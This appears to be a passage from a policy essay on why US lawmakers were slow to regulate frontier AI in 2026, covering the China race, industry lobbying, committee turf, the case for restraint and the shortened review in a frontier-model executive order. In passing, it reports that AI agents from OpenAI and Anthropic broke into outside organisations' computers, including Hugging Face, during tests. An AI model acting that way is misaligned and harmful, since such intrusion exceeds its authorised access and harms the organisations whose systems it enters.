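American politicians who oppose AI rules mention China more often than a shortage of experts. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could regulate themselves but that a moratorium would mean "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If a country slows down alone, its rivals may carry on, which is the same problem a company faces.

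The larger the US lead over China, the less this should worry the US government. Egan and colleagues report that US private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times China's, and that American companies released nearly twice as many notable models. Those figures suggest the United States could delay briefly and stay ahead, although investment and model counts don't show how many months ahead it is.

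Fear of China does not easily explain the administration's policy on chips either. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government whose first concern was staying ahead of China would probably not have approved these sales, unless it thought they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

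Fear of China can also be a reason to act. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to deal with national security concerns. A race with China also gives no one a reason to oppose research grants, since they don't delay any product, so it explains resistance to pauses and reviews much better than it explains small research budgets.

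### What the companies spend on politics

The AI industry can spend heavily on elections. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* describes Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In the summer of 2026 the fund spent more than $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. The maximum fine for a first violation of that law is one-eighth of that amount. Other legislators have probably noticed the spending, whatever its effect on the race.

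Truthout also reports that the five members of the House Democrats' commission on AI received unusually large sums from AI executives, investors and industry funds. This is weaker evidence of influence, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. One member, Zoe Lofgren, represents part of Silicon Valley and would have reason to listen to technology companies even if they gave her nothing. A change to a particular rule after a company objected to it would be stronger evidence.

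### Whose committee is it?

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI also have to decide which of them will write the law. Senate Democrats argued about this in November 2026, after winning a majority for the next Congress. In a letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for majority leader to provide a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested a select committee on the subject. Democrats had formed a working group three years earlier, but he told reporters, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

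Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, preferred a committee of both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted to require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies.

Senators who led or expected to lead committees were less keen. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair another committee, didn't immediately endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer had not said whether he supported the idea when he won on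 1 December.

A committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing, so a new committee with power over AI would take some of that control from existing chairs. Rep. Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House science committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Party leaders usually try to accommodate people in her position. When House Democrats created their AI commission, they gave seats to the top Democrats on two existing committees, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Lofgren's office.

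The pending bills would also put different departments in charge. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the main role to Homeland Security, the FRONTIER Act gives it to Commerce, and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, said she wanted the work "out in the open" at Commerce rather than hidden in the national security agencies.

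But a new committee might not have made much difference. Van Hollen's would have left the writing of laws to the existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. Even a committee with sole control of the subject would have had to settle lawmakers' disagreements about what the law should do. Ted Lieu, a Democratic leader in the House, would reject any bill that, like the original version of the FRONTIER Act, stops states from passing stricter laws. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a wider split between Democrats who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation.

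### The case for restraint

All these explanations assume that governments should have done more. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, disagrees. He accepted that models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos raised legitimate concerns and that the country needed defences. But he said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic was already keeping Mythos from the public. According to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*, he thought people who fear an AI catastrophe were using the model to create permanent new institutions in Washington.

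The forecasting record gives this view some support. According to Naam, AI still can't reliably handle real tasks nearly as long as the *AI 2027* scenario projected for late 2026. A government that had built a licensing system around that projection would now be applying it to systems that didn't behave as expected.

Rules can also fail to cover the risks they are meant to address, even when lawmakers have just seen an example. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the government order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents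 outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered it. The sponsors had little time to revise the bill after the disclosure, which is part of the argument for waiting.

Delaying a model's release is also expensive. If a model would earn $1 billion a month, a three-month review before release postpones $3 billion in revenue, and the model's customers may lose more than that. Some would be hospitals and banks that could use the model to find flaws in their computers.

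Other supporters of restraint worry about who would benefit from regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that a patchwork of state laws favours large companies that can afford to comply with all of them (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, warned of political abuse. He said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", and that he didn't want oversight to be turned against "politically unfavored actors". Anyone who proposes to let a minister suspend a model should take this objection seriously, though it is a better argument for setting precise legal limits on the power than for withholding it.

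Egan and colleagues also want to avoid heavy regulation, but they think waiting would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because defences take time to develop. They add that a disaster could set the industry back further than careful rules would, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, so the errors in the forecasts aren't all reasons to wait. Sacks's point about Mythos depends on every developer making the same choice as Anthropic, and Anthropic itself dropped its general promise to pause.

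The arguments for government restraint apply most strongly to licences and fixed thresholds, which can hold back useful products. They apply much less to grants, prizes and better tests, so people who favour restraint for the reasons Sacks gives could consistently support a large research budget.

### From 90 days to 30

The American order on frontier models helps test these explanations because the White House changed it within two weeks and journalists learned much about who had objected. Trump's advisers began work on it after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Under the May draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most powerful models for review for up to 90 days before release. The draft ruled out compulsory licences.

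Some companies wanted 14 days instead, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). But the industry was divided. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May, and some chief executives were already travelling to Washington. Sacks had earlier indicated that he could accept the draft, but the night before the ceremony he objected that the voluntary review could become compulsory in practice and that a future administration could abuse it. Politico reported that he called Trump the next morning without telling White House staff, and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. Trump cancelled the signing.

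The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped persuade Trump. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Trump's own explanation was that the order "gets in the way" at a time when the United States was "leading China" and "leading everybody".

On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the executive order that asks for up to 30 days (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The earlier figure was 90 days, and some companies had wanted 14.

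That result fits the lobbying explanation and fear of China equally well, because a president who worried only about losing the lead would also have shortened the review. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the people who lobbied Trump argued that delay would help China. It would have been easier if he had shortened a review that the companies were happy with, or kept one they disliked.

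Sacks's main objection, that a voluntary review could become compulsory, probably had less effect on the final text than his telephone call had on the ceremony. The signed order kept the review but shortened it from 90 days to 30. This dealt with the complaint about lost time, which was the one Trump repeated in public, but a 30-day review can become compulsory as easily as a 90-day one.

The order counts against the simplest version of the voter explanation, because the government acted in response to a company's announcement, before any public disaster. However, a voluntary review costs taxpayers very little, so a president doesn't need much reward for creating one. The shortage of experts helps explain why officials acted only when Anthropic told them about Mythos, but it can't explain the cut, because officials with few testers would need more time with a model.

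It also seemed unclear which agency was in charge. In early May the Commerce Department's standards institute announced that major companies would share unreleased models with it, but by 21 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The draft order's plan to give the Treasury a leading role surprised people who expected the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies to do the work. The signed order still gave the Treasury its clearinghouse, so this disagreement doesn't seem to have decided the outcome. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that another draft, which would have created a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, also stalled.

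In some ways the administration did what supporters of restraint recommend. It waited for evidence and then responded with a narrow, voluntary measure, mostly about hacking. Sacks, one of the best-known of these supporters, still tried to stop the measure.

### After the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. If governments act once a danger becomes visible, we would expect them to have done much more that autumn than in the spring.

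Britain announced more money in October, including £120 million for AISI. In the United States, the White House and six companies agreed a voluntary accord in September, and Congress passed no law. Several states had new AI laws by then, but most can't have been responses to the incidents. California's had been in force since January, and the governor of Illinois signed one in July, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, so legislators must have done most of the work earlier.

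Republican leaders in Congress mostly held their positions. Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, thought no bill was ready for a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that their party hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to regulate itself first. That may have been his sincere view, since he was about to retire and needed neither votes nor donations.

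This weakens the claim that the United States was waiting for evidence. Before the summer, supporters of restraint could say that no AI agent had attacked an outside company by itself. Most of them still supported restraint after that stopped being true. They could fairly point out that nobody had died and that OpenAI had paused some of its own training, as Johnson thought companies should if they wanted to slow down.

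The British funding is consistent with the idea that governments with their own experts do more. AISI already existed, so ministers had somewhere to send the money and people who could explain what it would buy. But the funding places no requirements on developers, so companies have little reason to lobby against it, and it doesn't slow anyone in the race to build advanced AI. Britain can also set its budget without the approval of many committee chairs. Any of these differences could explain why it moved faster than Washington.

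American states are a better comparison with Congress, because many of the same voters elect both. State legislators hardly have more access to AI experts than Congress does, and the industry's spending against Bores shows that companies pressure them too. They still passed laws, so neither a shortage of experts nor lobbying can be enough to prevent legislation, although lobbying may help explain why the fines are so small. States aren't responsible for competition with China, so their laws fit the explanation based on the race. But one party often controls a whole state government, which makes it easier to pass almost any law.

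In November, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports an estimate that AI came up in 40% of congressional races. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing "too fast".

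Voters can evidently care about AI before it causes a catastrophe. It's less clear that they would reward a government for preventing one. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and many people dislike data centres because of their electricity bills, which they see every month. Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted after the government spent money, whereas the exit poll recorded what people said influenced them. The poll also can't show whether a politician who funded safety research in 2023, when far fewer people were talking about AI, would have benefited.

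The new majority hasn't agreed on a bill. Lawmakers still disagree about its central ideas and whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press. More than 50 advocacy groups have asked Democratic leaders to keep allies of the big technology companies from chairing the key committees, which suggests the groups expect lobbying and committee politics to matter as much as before.

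Even a united Democratic party would need Republican votes. Trump has opposed most regulation of AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats would be up to 31 votes short of the 290 needed in the House and 11 short of the 67 needed in the Senate. Cruz, a Republican, has said he hopes to find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".
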